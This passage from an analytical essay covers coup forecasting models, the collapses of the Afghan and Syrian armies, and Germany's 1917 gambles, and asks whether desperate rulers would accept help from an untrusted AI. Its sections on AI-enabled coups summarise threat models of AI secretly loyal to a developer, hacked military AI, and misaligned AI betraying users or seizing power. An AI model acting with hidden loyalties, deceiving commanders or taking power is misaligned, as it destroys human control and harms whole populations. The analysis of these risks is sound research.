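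### Forecasts and outcomes up to 2023

Ward and Beger tested their model by checking what it would have forecast each year from earlier data alone. For 2016 it ranked Turkey 26th of 161 countries for any coup attempt and 11th for a failed one, and a failed attempt came that July. Its 2015 forecast had not marked Turkey as a high risk, so the rise was informative. But only two to four attempts were happening worldwide each year, so anyone who raised an alarm for the top 26 countries would usually have been wrong about more than 20 of them.

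| Event | Estimated risk | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, July 2016 (failed) | 26th of 161 countries | Ward and Beger, calculated afterwards from data up to 2015 |
| Mali, August 2020 and May 2021 | In the top 25 | Cebotari and colleagues, average for 2020–22 |
| Myanmar, February 2021 | Outside the top 25 | Cebotari and colleagues, average for 2020–22 |
| Chad, April 2021 | In the top 25 | Cebotari and colleagues, average for 2020–22 |
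| Niger, July 2023 | 99th percentile | Cebotari and colleagues, estimate for 2022 |

Beger and Ward later scored a newer model on the years 2010 to 2019, which had 18 coup attempts and a base rate of 1.2%. On the Predictive Heuristics site they reported an AUC-ROC of 0.81, meaning that the model would give a random country-year with an attempt a higher risk than a random one without about 81% of the time. The AUC-PR, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, was only 0.047. That is about four times the base rate, but on average about 95 alarms in 100 were still false. The AUC-PR is much lower than the AUC-ROC because coups are rare, just as the rarity of onsets kept the Task Force model's precision low.

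The IMF model has the best results. Cebotari and colleagues trained it on data up to 2019 and then estimated the risks for 2020–22. The 25 countries it rated riskiest included nine of the ten that had coups in those years, all but Myanmar, for a recall of 90%. Precision was 36% (9 of 25), helped by the three-year window and an unusual wave of coups.

The ranking is also not quite a forecast, because it averages estimates for three years, each based on the previous year's data. A coup in 2020 could therefore raise a country's estimate for 2021 and move it up the ranking. Niger gives a fairer picture of how well the model could predict a coup. Its risk rose from the 72nd percentile in 2020 to the 95th in 2021 and the 99th in 2022, before the successful coup in July 2023. Cebotari and colleagues chose not to report results for high-risk countries that had no coup, because of the political sensitivities,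 so outsiders can't examine the false alarms.

The claims for CoupCast in 2021 are harder to assess. *Predicting Regime Change* credits CoupCast with predicting upheavals in Chad and Mali that year, but doesn't give a rank or probability for either, or the number of other countries CoupCast flagged. One Earth Future's archive has the monthly estimates for that period, so someone could check. Mali was easy to predict because soldiers had seized power there only nine months earlier and the team had already recoded the country as a military government.

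Chad was a less obvious case. President Idriss Déby died fighting rebels who had invaded from Libya, as Security Council Report's *July 2021 Monthly Forecast* (2021) recorded, and the army then installed his son in breach of the constitution. A high rank for Chad would have correctly predicted the coup, but not how it came about. The US government declined to call it a coup, though Powell counted it among the successful ones when he spoke to Index on Censorship (2025).

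Masunda (2025), in *Predicting coups in real time*, argues that a random forest could have warned of Guinea's September 2021 coup months ahead. This is weak evidence that the model can forecast coups, because it was tested on a single coup after the event.

### The coups of 2025 and 2026

CoupCast had stopped publishing estimates by the time of the next coups, so they have no CoupCast rank. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2024) is the nearest public forecast. It pooled the judgements of 95 people on whether a coup would succeed anywhere on the continent within six months. Their estimate was between 49% and 54% in the last months of 2024, and no coup succeeded in the next six months. It had fallen to 28% by October 2025, when an elite army unit took power in Madagascar and President Andry Rajoelina fled the country. Events with a 28% chance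 should happen fairly often, so one miss doesn't discredit the forecasters, but their estimate was lower before the coup than before the six months without one.

Soldiers in Guinea-Bissau seized power later that year, a day before the official election results were due (The Soufan Center, 2025). The timing fits the models' use of election dates. In Benin, an attempt failed after regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened, according to the military magazine ADF. In January 2026, the authorities in Burkina Faso announced that they had stopped a coup. Timbuktu Institute's *Burkina Faso* (2026) reports that the alleged accomplices named Paul-Henri Damiba, a former ruler then living in exile in Togo, as its main instigator.

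On the night of 28 August 2026, soldiers in Niger attacked the presidential palace, the national broadcaster and the airport, which Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026) described as the usual targets of a coup in the region. The government regained control after several hours of fighting, and Russia said that its troops had helped. That same month the PRS Group, which sells country-risk ratings, had raised its score for the stability of Niger's government. PRS Group's *Niger Coup Attempt & ICRG Risk Metrics* (2026) explained that the junta had survived several coups and plots earlier in the year, and noted that the score is one of about 22 the company considers. The statistical models treat recent coup attempts as a sign of danger, which was the better rule in this case. Before the August attempt, an analyst had told DW that Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso were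 particularly at risk.

### Is a ruler at risk of a coup desperate?

Even a ruler at high risk of a coup is usually not desperate enough to enlist an AI that is likely to betray him. In 2017 Ward and Beger gave Turkey a 10% chance of a coup attempt and a 4% chance of a successful one, among the highest risks in the world. A ruler with those odds has a 96% chance of surviving the year. Suppose he accepts any betrayal risk below 1 − p/q, where p is his chance of survival without the AI and q is his chance with an AI that stays loyal. He would then accept a risk of less than 4%, even if the AI made him perfectly safe from his rivals.

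At a 4% annual risk of losing power, a ruler has about a 66% chance of lasting a decade. If he looks that far ahead, the betrayal risk he would accept rises to about a third. But a ruler planning that far ahead also has time to look for safer help.

A ruler facing a coup becomes desperate suddenly, when he discovers a plot or hears gunfire near the palace. He can't build a data centre or negotiate with an escaped AI in a few hours, which is how long the fighting in Niamey lasted, so he has to use what is already there. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public by making a FaceTime call to a television station. A ruler whose army already uses an AI for surveillance or drones could, with a single order, authorise it to act without human approval. For coup-prone regimes, knowing what AI the security forces already have may be more useful than refining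 coup forecasts.

Jun Sudduth's *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival* (2017) argues that leaders become less likely to start weakening the army as the risk of a coup rises, because purging officers or building up a rival guard may provoke the coup they fear. If the argument carries over to AI, a badly frightened ruler would hesitate to replace his soldiers with machines where his officers could see it, and would prefer an AI he could bring in quietly or all at once. Some rulers hire foreign troops for protection instead.

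Coup models also leave out what happens to deposed rulers. Rajoelina escaped abroad, and Damiba lived in exile for years after his fall. A ruler who expects a safe exit like theirs has less reason to gamble to stay in power. But when a deposed ruler is accused of plotting his return, his successors have a reason not to let the next deposed ruler leave.

Coup plotters may also want an AI's help. An officer might be desperate if he is about to lose his post, as the head of Niger's presidential guard reportedly was in 2023. Suppose he has decided to act and has a 50% chance of success, which is about the historical average, but would have a 90% chance with a loyal AI. If failure means ruin, he would accept up to a 44% risk that the AI betrayed him. An AI adviser would also spare him from recruiting human accomplices who might inform on him, which would leave forecasters with even fewer signs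 of a plot.

### AI in place of soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove the main obstacle to seizing power, the need for other people's cooperation. Even dictators rely on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. Mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If robots and drones that obeyed one person could fully replace soldiers, that person would not have to win anyone over.

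The study covers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. According to the study, leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup using such AI, and it could happen in an established democracy. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI follow his orders, and leave it unclear what the system should do when an order is illegal. The head of an AI company might tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, which armies would eventually buy. Others might hack the military's AI or secretly build a force of their own. Only part of the army would have to be automated, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest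 of the army from intervening.

Existing coup models would probably miss the risk of an AI-enabled coup. Ward and Beger's model ranked the United States 103rd of 161 countries in 2017, with a 2% risk, which they attributed to its infant mortality. The London students' models gave no warning of the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 or the storming of Brazil's government buildings two years later. Neither project measured who controls advanced AI, which according to Forethought matters more than poverty or past coups.

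Most of the potential coup leaders in Forethought's study are not desperate. It suggests that many of them would try to seize power only if they had a clear opportunity, so it recommends denying them one, for instance by buying military AI from several suppliers and auditing systems for hidden loyalties. An early warning of desperation would not identify a secure company chief with exclusive access to a powerful model. The study does allow for desperation in wartime, when a military that feared for the country's existence might see badly vetted AI as the lesser evil.

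Forethought thinks that a coup aided by a deceptively misaligned AI might succeed for a while, until the AI took power itself, but that people are less likely to use an obviously misaligned AI. That reluctance is plausible for an opportunist, who can keep his current position without a coup, but much less so for a ruler with a 5% chance of survival, who might knowingly accept a 90% risk of betrayal.

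AI with secret loyalties would be particularly dangerous for rulers of poor, coup-prone countries. An AI that replaced a ruler's soldiers would not need to be paid or flattered, but it might be loyal to the company or government that supplied it. Forethought expects hidden loyalties to be hardest to find when the developer's AI is much stronger than the inspector's. A regime far behind the frontier would have little chance of finding them, and its human army might already be gone by the time it did.

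## Afghanistan 2021 and Syria 2024: armies that collapsed sooner than forecast

A ruler who survives every coup can still lose power within days if his soldiers stop fighting. Ashraf Ghani's government in Afghanistan fell that way in August 2021, and Bashar al-Assad's in Syria in December 2024. Both armies had well-known weaknesses, but hardly anyone expected them to break up so fast. Research on surrender helps explain the speed and suggests what outsiders should have watched.

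### Why surrender spreads

An army can win only if enough of its soldiers fight, so a soldier who stays at his post while the others run takes risks for nothing. Lehmann and Zhukov (2017) argue in *Until the Bitter End* that soldiers therefore try to guess what their comrades will do from what other soldiers did in earlier battles.

In a simplified version of their model, a soldier who fights loses c, and gains v if enough of his comrades fight too. A soldier who gives up loses k, for example through punishment by his own side or mistreatment as a prisoner. If he thinks there is a chance π that enough others will fight, then fighting is worth πv − c to him and giving up is worth −k, so he fights when π is greater than (c − k)/v.

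With invented values of v = 10, c = 4 and k = 1, the soldier will fight if he thinks the chance that the others will fight is above 30%. If the enemy promises him amnesty and cash, so that giving up becomes slightly attractive and k falls to −1, that threshold rises to 50%. If his own side has also stopped paying him, and v falls to 6, the threshold rises to 83%.

Lehmann and Zhukov tested whether surrender spreads using data on 597 battles in 82 wars between states from 1939 to 2011. They recorded how many soldiers each army lost to surrender in each battle, and how many had surrendered earlier in the same war. They controlled for battle size, the balance of forces and which side was attacking. They also allowed for lasting differences between armies and between wars, so that surrenders caused by an army's poor discipline would not be mistaken for contagion.

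Earlier surrenders were a strong predictor of later ones. When an army's past surrenders were one standard deviation higher, the number surrendering in the current battle (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.27 standard deviations higher. For the Soviet army in an average summer battle of the Second World War, Lehmann and Zhukov's model predicts about 69,000 surrenders if no Soviet soldiers had surrendered recently. If 300,000 had, roughly the number taken at Smolensk in 1941, it predicts about 297,000, a rise of 330%. Surrenders by other armies fighting the same enemy had a smaller effect, a rise of 139%.

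Soldiers were more likely to surrender if generals in their army had recently done so, and generals were more likely to surrender if other generals had. Surrender was also more contagious when the enemy had ratified the Geneva Conventions on the treatment of prisoners, and Lehmann and Zhukov found no clear contagion when it had not. National power, conscription and regime type, the strongest variable in the Task Force model, each explained almost none of the variation between battles.

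These results are correlations, and an army falling apart for another reason, such as hunger, would also surrender in one battle after another. The data cover only conventional wars between states. In a civil war, a soldier may be surrendering to people from his own province, which probably makes surrender easier. Lehmann and Zhukov also say that they do not explain how the first surrenders start, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

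The start of a collapse may be very hard to predict. Suppose an army holds 100 outposts. One will surrender unprompted, another after hearing of one surrender, another after hearing of two, and so on up to 99, so the whole army collapses. If the commander who would have surrendered after one surrender waits for two instead, only the first outpost surrenders. An inspector counting men and weapons would find no difference between the two armies.

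### Breakpoints

Military analysts have more often looked for a level of losses at which a unit reaches its breakpoint, the moment when it has to stop attacking or defending, whatever its commander wanted. The US Army defines an enemy unit as suppressed once it has lost 3% of its people or equipment, neutralised at 10% and destroyed at 30%. The Army has used these figures for decades, but the military historian Shawn Woodford could not find out where they came from (*Breakpoints in U.S. Army Doctrine*).

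Most combat models and wargames also calculate breakpoints from casualties. Yet Woodford knew of only two studies of the subject since 1954, and both suggested that casualties alone seldom force a unit to stop. Lehmann and Zhukov got a similar result. When they replaced past surrenders in their model with past deaths and injuries, and then with the ratio of enemy losses to an army's own, neither measure predicted surrender.

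A forecaster who relies on casualty counts could therefore miss an army that is about to collapse, or raise false alarms about one that will keep fighting despite heavy losses. Surrenders are a better sign, though an army can recover from those too. Russian troops fled parts of Ukraine in autumn 2022, but the rest of the army did not follow.

### How the Afghan army came apart

The most detailed official account of the Afghan collapse is *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the US government's watchdog on its spending there. The US Defense and State Departments mostly refused to answer SIGAR's questions, so it relied heavily on former Afghan officials, many of whom blame Ghani or one another. The Afghanistan War Commission is due to report on a further inquiry in August 2027.

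Over 20 years the United States spent nearly $90 billion on Afghan forces that could not operate without American aircraft, mechanics and supply systems. In February 2020 it signed a deal with the Taliban to withdraw all its troops and contractors. The Afghan government was not a party to the deal. American airstrikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the signing.

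President Joe Biden confirmed the withdrawal on 14 April 2021. Three quarters of the mechanics who maintained Afghan aircraft under American contracts left between April and June. Sami Sadat, one of the last Afghan generals to hold a major command, told SIGAR that 60% of the Black Hawk helicopters were out of action within months. Many outposts could get supplies only by air. A woman in Ghazni province described soldiers who were drinking rainwater when they surrendered, after the Taliban had surrounded them for a week.

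The Taliban made it easy for Afghan forces to stop fighting. Taliban representatives phoned outpost commanders, sometimes more than ten times, and sent village elders to tell them that nobody was coming to help. The Taliban offered amnesty and sometimes money. Many soldiers and police had not been paid for months, so even 5,000 afghanis (about $60) for the journey home was tempting. According to one former official, when the police left, the soldiers beside them assumed that the police had made a deal, feared a massacre and ran as well.

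In May 2021 at least 200 soldiers surrendered at six bases in Baghlan province, and 26 outposts and bases in four other provinces surrendered after private talks. By 19 June the Taliban controlled 134 of the country's 407 districts and were contesting another 178. They took their first provincial capital on 6 August, and 33 of the 34 provinces within ten days. When they reached Kabul on 15 August, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. According to Sadat, the first corps commander to surrender was a man Ghani had chosen for his family connections.

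Unpaid wages alone were a poor warning sign, because the army had kept fighting through years of unreliable pay. They were evidence that the army was vulnerable, and the surrenders in May showed that the Taliban had found a way to exploit this.

Nobody knew how many men the Afghan government had left. It had about 300,000 soldiers and police on its books, but Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister, claimed that at least 80% of them were "ghosts", men who had deserted, died or never existed and whose pay others were taking. That would leave 60,000 at most. Other former officials told SIGAR that the problem had largely disappeared from the army once it began enrolling soldiers with fingerprints and other biometric data.

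SIGAR's audit found duplicate or invalid identity numbers in fewer than 5% of about 175,000 army records. But a soldier with a valid record may have gone home, and the pandemic had stopped the inspections that checked who was present. The worst discrepancies were in the police. A journalist told SIGAR that one official believed 14,000 police were defending Kandahar city, then learned shortly before the collapse that there were 700.

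Payenda's figure is probably too high for the army, since it is hard to reconcile with the audit. But even if the true share of ghost soldiers was half what he said, an official who planned Kabul's defence around the recorded troop numbers would have been badly wrong.

### The estimates of how long Kabul would hold

Many officials saw that the Afghan government might not survive the American withdrawal. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, warned Pakistani officials of a possible collapse in February 2021. In March John Sopko, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, said the government "probably would face collapse" after a complete withdrawal. Neither man said when the collapse would come. *HFAC Afghanistan Report Executive Summary* (2024), by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cites Sopko's warning as one of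 those that, in the majority's view, Biden ignored.

Officials who gave dates for the collapse were much too optimistic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reconstructed what US intelligence agencies thought in June and at the start of August. Martinez (2021), in *Kabul could soon fall to Taliban*, reported a gloomier analysis by the US military. DW's *German spies saw Kabul fall as 'rather unlikely'* (2021) described leaked minutes of a German crisis meeting held two days before Kabul fell.

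| Date in 2021 | Source of the estimate | Estimate | Time actually left |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | US intelligence agencies | At least six more months | About two months |
| 25 June | President Ghani | Six months to stabilise the country | 51 days |
| Early August | Prevailing view in Washington | No serious threat to Kabul until late autumn | Two weeks or less |
| 10–12 August | US military | Kabul cut off in 30 to 60 days, and could fall in 90 | Three to five days |
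| 13 August | German foreign intelligence | Immediate takeover "rather unlikely" | Two days |

The Americans shortened their estimates as the news got worse, but not fast enough. In June they overestimated the time left roughly threefold, and by the second week of August at least eighteenfold. Some reports described the last American estimate as a warning that Kabul could fall "within" 90 days, and it did. But an official who used that estimate to plan an evacuation would still have expected at least a month before the city was cut off.

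The German agency reasoned that the Taliban had no interest in taking Kabul before the Americans had finished leaving. That may have been a fair reading of the Taliban's intentions, but it did not allow for the defenders collapsing before then. The agency did warn that the departure of Afghan leaders could speed up the city's fall.

SIGAR concluded that the US military and intelligence agencies overestimated how long the Afghan army could last because they failed to account for morale. They mostly counted what the United States had supplied and what Afghan units had done. The military also changed how it measured progress five times during the American troop surge that began in 2009, so it could not track the trend over the years.

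Morale is hard to measure, but surrenders are visible, and journalists were reporting them in Afghanistan by the end of May 2021. An observer who treated those reports as a warning would have had about three months before Kabul fell, rather than the nine days left after the first provincial capital fell.

The objection to using surrenders as a warning sign is that they had happened before. In 2015 the Taliban captured the city of Kunduz, and the army's 215th Corps, in Helmand, collapsed. Three years later the Taliban nearly took the city of Ghazni. A forecaster who predicted the fall of Kabul each time would have been wrong, because American aircraft and special forces intervened. The loss of a foreign protector was also a false alarm in 1989, when Soviet troops left Afghanistan and Mohammad Najibullah's government survived for three more years.

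Spreading surrenders and a departing ally are a better warning together than either is alone. Surrenders were spreading in both 2015 and the summer of 2021, but in 2015 the Americans were still there to intervene, and in 2021 they were leaving. This rule fits the Afghan record neatly, which is a reason to distrust it. It was drawn in hindsight from a handful of episodes in one country, and Syria is a harder test.

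### Ghani's last weeks

By July Ghani was in as much danger as any ruler in the world, but he does not seem to have believed it. Many Afghan leaders thought their country was too important for the Americans to abandon. A former interior minister told SIGAR that Afghan intelligence had told Ghani about the withdrawal five days before Biden announced it. The vice president called it an American plot, and Ghani's circle ignored the briefing.

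Former officials also said that people were afraid to bring Ghani bad news. His staff filtered his ministers' reports and even his press summaries. Near the end he realised this, and according to Payenda he responded by doubting everything he heard. He went on chairing four-hour meetings on procurement while provinces were falling. On 1 August, two weeks before he fled, he promised a plan that would improve security within six months.

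Many of Ghani's decisions make more sense as protection against a coup. He replaced almost all the army's corps commanders in 2021. Sadat says that in the final week Ghani removed young American-trained officers and brought back older generals from the communist era, whom he trusted more. Jun Sudduth's work on coup-proofing would lead one to expect the opposite from a frightened ruler, though Ghani may have feared his officers more than their reaction to being replaced.

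On 25 June, Ghani asked Biden for more money and military aid, and that summer he was reportedly in talks to bring in foreign security contractors. He also called on civilians to take up arms. But he gave little support to the regional strongmen who had fought the Taliban in the 1990s and wanted weapons to do it again. His national security adviser, Hamdullah Mohib, told SIGAR that arming their militias would have created perfect conditions for a civil war, and that the government doubted the strongmen had as much power as they claimed.

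Ghani kept the strongmen at arm's length, as allies who might have turned on him. Under the rule for accepting risky help, a leader should do this if he thinks his chances are still good. Ghani rated his chances far higher than an outsider who knew only how badly the war was going would have. Such an outsider would have thought him close to desperate and expected him to take almost any ally.

DW's *US warns Kabul could fall 'within 90 days'* (2021) reported that President Ashraf Ghani flew to Mazar-i-Sharif, the main city of the north, on 11 August to rally its defenders. The city fell three days later. That afternoon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Ghani sat with an adviser in the palace gardens making plans to support the economy. He was due to address the nation that evening but never did. The next day he left by helicopter for Uzbekistan.

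President Ghani's departure ended the remaining resistance. A squadron commander told SIGAR that he had arrived in Kabul on 14 August with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city. After Ghani left, anyone who could fly an aircraft took it to Tajikistan or Uzbekistan. Some Afghan and American officials think Kabul would not have fallen on 15 August if he had stayed.

### Damascus, December 2024

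Assad's army collapsed within eleven days after rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from north-western Syria on 27 November 2024. The rebels had taken most of Aleppo, one of the country's two largest cities, by 30 November. According to SBS's *Syria's Bashar al-Assad* (2024), they captured Hama on 5 December, and Homs fell at about the same time as Damascus, on 8 December.

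Nobody has published an inquiry into the Syrian army like SIGAR's, so the evidence comes mostly from journalists. Al Majalla's *Revealed* describes soldiers who refused to fight and surrendered en masse, and others who crossed into Iraq. A reporter for New Lines Magazine saw hundreds of abandoned, burning or destroyed military vehicles along one road, including tanks from the Second World War. The reporter also saw soldiers without ammunition walking home.

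Some warning signs had been visible for a while. Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed militias had saved Assad in the previous decade. By late 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had supplied some of his best infantry. On 4 December Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers, which suggests he knew pay was a problem, but it came too late to do much good.

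Syria lacked the warning sign that worked best in Afghanistan, a recent wave of surrenders. The front lines had hardly moved since 2020, so analysts had no such wave to notice and Syrian soldiers had none to learn from. On Lehmann and Zhukov's account, mass surrender is unlikely without a recent precedent. Yet the army broke almost at the first serious attack. The analyst Aron Lund told reporters that it never recovered from losing Aleppo and grew weaker the further the rebels advanced, which fits Lehmann and Zhukov's account. Contagion may explain why the collapse continued, but it would have given no warning before the end of November.

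There are no official estimates of how long Damascus would hold, as there are for Kabul, and there was barely time to make any. The surprise seems to have been widespread. Bassam al-Kuwatli, who leads a small opposition party, said that "no one expected the regime to crumble this fast".

Earlier forecasts had predicted Assad's fall too soon. In December 2011 Frederic Hof, a senior official at the US State Department, told Congress that Assad's government was the equivalent of a "dead man walking", but it lasted another 13 years. Foreign forces kept it in power, as they did the government in Kabul in 2015. An analyst who had learned from Hof's mistake would have been slow to warn of a collapse in 2024.

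### Assad's last days

Assad seems to have understood his position faster than Ghani did. Reuters interviewed 14 people who knew about his final days, and they described a leader "casting around for outside help" before he turned to planning his escape, according to The Jerusalem Post's version of the report. On 7 December, hours before he left, he met about 30 army and security chiefs at the defence ministry and told them that Russian help was on its way, according to people familiar with the meeting (Nakhoul, Gebeily and colleagues, *Assad's final hours in Syria*, 2024, carried by The New Arab).

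The lie was sensible if surrender depends on what soldiers expect of one another. Commanders who think Russian aircraft are coming have a reason to keep fighting and to believe that neighbouring commanders will too.

Assad hid his plans even from his brother and cousins. That evening he asked his adviser Bouthaina Shaaban to prepare a speech, former officials told Al Mounes and Ketz (2024, *A palace in shock*). His staff hoped the speech would bring a peaceful end to the war, according to The New York Times' *Deception and betrayal*. Like Ghani, he never gave it. He flew to a Russian air base on the coast and then to Moscow, where some of his children were already waiting and where Russia gave him asylum.

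Assad gave a different account. In a statement published in his name nine days after he fled, he said that he had not planned to leave and that Russia had made him go (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2024). He has an obvious interest in saying so. In either account, Russia controlled his escape route, and it was available when he needed it.

### Could either ruler have used an outside offer?

If a capable but untrusted AI had offered its services to the rulers of Afghanistan and Syria, the offer would have been useful only while each ruler still had an army and wanted the help. There was hardly any time when both were true.

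The Afghan government had time to enlist an AI in 2021 but no desire to do so. The three months from the surrenders in May to mid-August would have been too short to build a data centre or a drone factory, but an AI running on computers abroad could have begun advising the government within days. It might have worked out from phone records how many police there really were in Kandahar, but it could not have repaired a helicopter or carried water to an outpost. The army's own records would have been little help to it, because American contractors controlled the main inventory system and field units kept their records on paper.

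Talking to soldiers may have been the most useful thing an AI could have done quickly for the Afghan government. The Taliban broke many garrisons with telephone calls and social media posts, which cost them very little. A persuasive AI with the army's telephone numbers and access to its radio network could have answered every call by telling each commander that his neighbours were holding and help was coming. Granting that access would have been a serious step, since the same system could just as easily have told them all to go home. The messages would also have stopped working once commanders noticed that the promised help never came.

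Assad had the desire but almost no time, since he fled eight days after losing Aleppo. Like a ruler facing a coup, he could have used only an AI that his army already had, because a new one would have had to learn to work within a chain of command that was collapsing.

He also had a place to go into exile. The weak leader in the earlier example has a 5% chance of survival, values exile at 0.4, and loses the offer if he fights on. If an AI with a week to work could raise his chance only to 20%, staying would be worth at most 0.2 to him, so he should leave even if he were certain the AI was loyal. Without the offer of exile, he would accept up to a 75% risk of betrayal for the same help.

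Both rulers behaved as this arithmetic suggests, though two cases are little evidence. Ghani had good reason to fear the Taliban, who killed Najibullah when they took Kabul in 1996, but unlike Najibullah he had a helicopter. A ruler who could not fly out, or whom no country would accept, might have acted very differently in his last week in power.

An early offer of asylum would probably have failed with Ghani, who still thought in June that he would win. A late, public offer could have hastened the collapse, because soldiers have little reason to stay at their posts once they learn that their president is preparing to leave. Assad evidently thought so, given how carefully he hid his plans. Whoever makes such an offer needs a private channel to the ruler, preferably one that bypasses the aides who filter his news.

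## Germany 1917–1918: which leaders gamble when they are losing

Ghani and Assad fled once their armies broke. Germany's leaders in the First World War instead took bigger and bigger risks, though their army was in far better shape for most of that time. In January 1917 they ordered a submarine campaign that they knew might bring the United States into the war. That April they helped Lenin, who hoped to see their own government fall as well as Russia's. In March 1918 they committed their best troops to a final offensive. The political scientist Hein Goemans explained such gambles by what leaders expect to happen to them after a defeat, a factor that the models of instability and coups leave out.

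### Why a small defeat can be as bad as a large one

In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) starts from the idea that a war continues until both sides have learned enough about each other's strength to agree on how it would probably end. The losing side should then settle, but Goemans argues that its leader may refuse, depending on the kind of government he runs.

*Fighting for Survival* (Goemans 2000) distinguishes three fates for a leader after a war. He may keep power, lose it, or lose it and also suffer exile, prison or death. After a modest defeat, a dictator can usually silence his critics and an elected leader can usually retire in safety, so both have a reason to stop fighting before the defeat becomes a disaster.

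In mixed regimes, which fall between dictatorship and democracy, several competing groups share power and exclude much of the population. The ruler is not repressive enough to hold down an angry public, and the people he has excluded have little reason to let him retire. Goemans found that only these rulers are likely to lose power and suffer further punishment whether their defeat is moderate or disastrous.

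Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a leader values victory at 1 and disaster at 0, and fighting on will end in one or the other. A dictator who values a modest defeat at 0.8 should fight on only if his chance of victory is above 80%. For an elected leader who values it at 0.4, the threshold is 40%. A mixed-regime ruler who expects a modest defeat to ruin him values it at 0, so any chance of victory is enough.

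The harshness of the punishment therefore matters less than how much it differs between a small defeat and a large one. A dictator who would be hanged after a disaster but survive a small defeat has a strong reason to settle. Goemans found that wars in which a mixed regime was losing lasted longer than others and killed more soldiers on both sides.

Imperial Germany was a mixed regime of this kind. Its parliament could approve or reject the budget, but only the Kaiser, with his chancellor's signature, could make peace. In Prussia, the largest German state, the voting system gave rich voters far more weight than poor ones. Herwig, in *War Termination in Historical Perspective*, collects remarks by prominent Germans who feared what would happen when the soldiers came home. The industrialist Walther Rathenau warned General Erich Ludendorff that lower-class wages would have to rise by 50% to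 prevent unrest. Alfred Hugenberg, who ran the arms maker Krupp, advised fellow industrialists to distract the people with hopes of new territory.

Men like these thought that a peace without gains would be dangerous, as Goemans's theory requires. But they feared for the social order and their own wealth, so their remarks are weaker evidence that the Kaiser or his generals expected prison or death.

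### The submarine decision

In November 1914, after the German advance stalled, the army's chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, told Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg that Germany could not beat Russia, France and Britain together, and recommended a separate peace with Russia. According to Herwig, Bethmann refused for the sake of Germany's war aims.

Two years later the war was still a stalemate. Germany offered peace talks in December 1916, after defeating Romania. German History in Documents and Images' *The German "Peace Offer"* describes the offer as ambiguous and arrogant. It also says the offer's failure eased the way to unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sank merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning.

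In a memorandum of December 1916, which the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command reproduces in English, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff promised that the submarine campaign would force Britain to sue for peace within five months. He estimated that Britain depended on about 10.75 million tons of shipping. If submarines sank 600,000 tons a month, Britain would lose 3 million tons in five months, and fear would keep another 1.2 million tons of neutral shipping away. He did not think Britain could endure losing this 4.2 million tons, or 39% of the shipping it depended on.

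According to the same collection's *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, German leaders knew the United States might enter the war but thought it would do so too late to matter. The treasury secretary, Karl Helfferich, had challenged this reasoning in February 1916, in a secret memorandum on an earlier version of the plan, when the navy was promising victory in six months. The Spectator (1917) reported that he pointed out that the navy had not proved its assumption, and warned that the campaign would probably bring in the United States and might hurt Germany more than Britain.

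Army and navy leaders agreed on 8 January 1917 to press the Kaiser for the submarine campaign, according to *9 January 1917 German Crown Council meeting*. The next day they argued that Britain would be out of the war before any American reaction could matter. Bethmann called the submarines Germany's "last card", but he gave way. In memoirs reproduced by the War Times Journal, Admiral Reinhard Scheer credited the chief of the naval staff and Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, who by then commanded the army with Ludendorff as his deputy.

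The campaign began on 1 February, and the United States broke off relations two days later and declared war in April. That month the submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, well above the target. Instead of suing for peace, Britain rationed its shipping, grew more food at home and began to sail merchant ships in escorted convoys, which cut the losses. Holtzendorff's tonnage forecast was roughly right, but he misjudged how the British government would respond.

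It is hard to tell whether this was a gamble for resurrection or a mistake. Holtzendorff described success as all but certain, and someone who believed him was not knowingly gambling. Ludendorff was on record as not believing that America could do Germany more damage as an enemy than it already had, according to the American ambassador, quoted in Mental Floss' *Germany's Fateful Gamble*. Bethmann, who doubted the forecast, fits Goemans's theory better, but the generals overruled him. An AI adviser that promised victory in five months, with figures to two decimal places, would exploit the same trust in confident forecasts, even if the ruler did not know he was desperate.

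In January 1917, a forecaster watching the front would have seen little sign of desperation in Germany. It had just beaten Romania, and it occupied large parts of France, Belgium and Russian Poland. Goemans argues that its rulers were still in trouble, because a draw would not have satisfied the people who had borne the burden of the war. To measure desperation, a forecaster needs to know both what result a ruler is heading for and what result he can survive.

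### Lenin's journey

In April 1917, a month after the fall of the Russian tsar, the German government let Vladimir Lenin and about 30 companions cross Germany by train on their way from Switzerland to Petrograd. It also set aside millions of marks for revolutionary propaganda in Russia. Lenin and the German government both wanted Russia out of the war, but Lenin also wanted a workers' revolution in Germany, and the government could not expect him to obey orders once he had left.

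This was the closest the war came to the enlistment of an untrusted ally, and for a while it worked. Lenin's Bolsheviks took power in November. In March 1918 they signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, under which Russia lost, by Herwig's figures, 30% of its population and half its industry. Germany could now move large numbers of troops to the Western Front.

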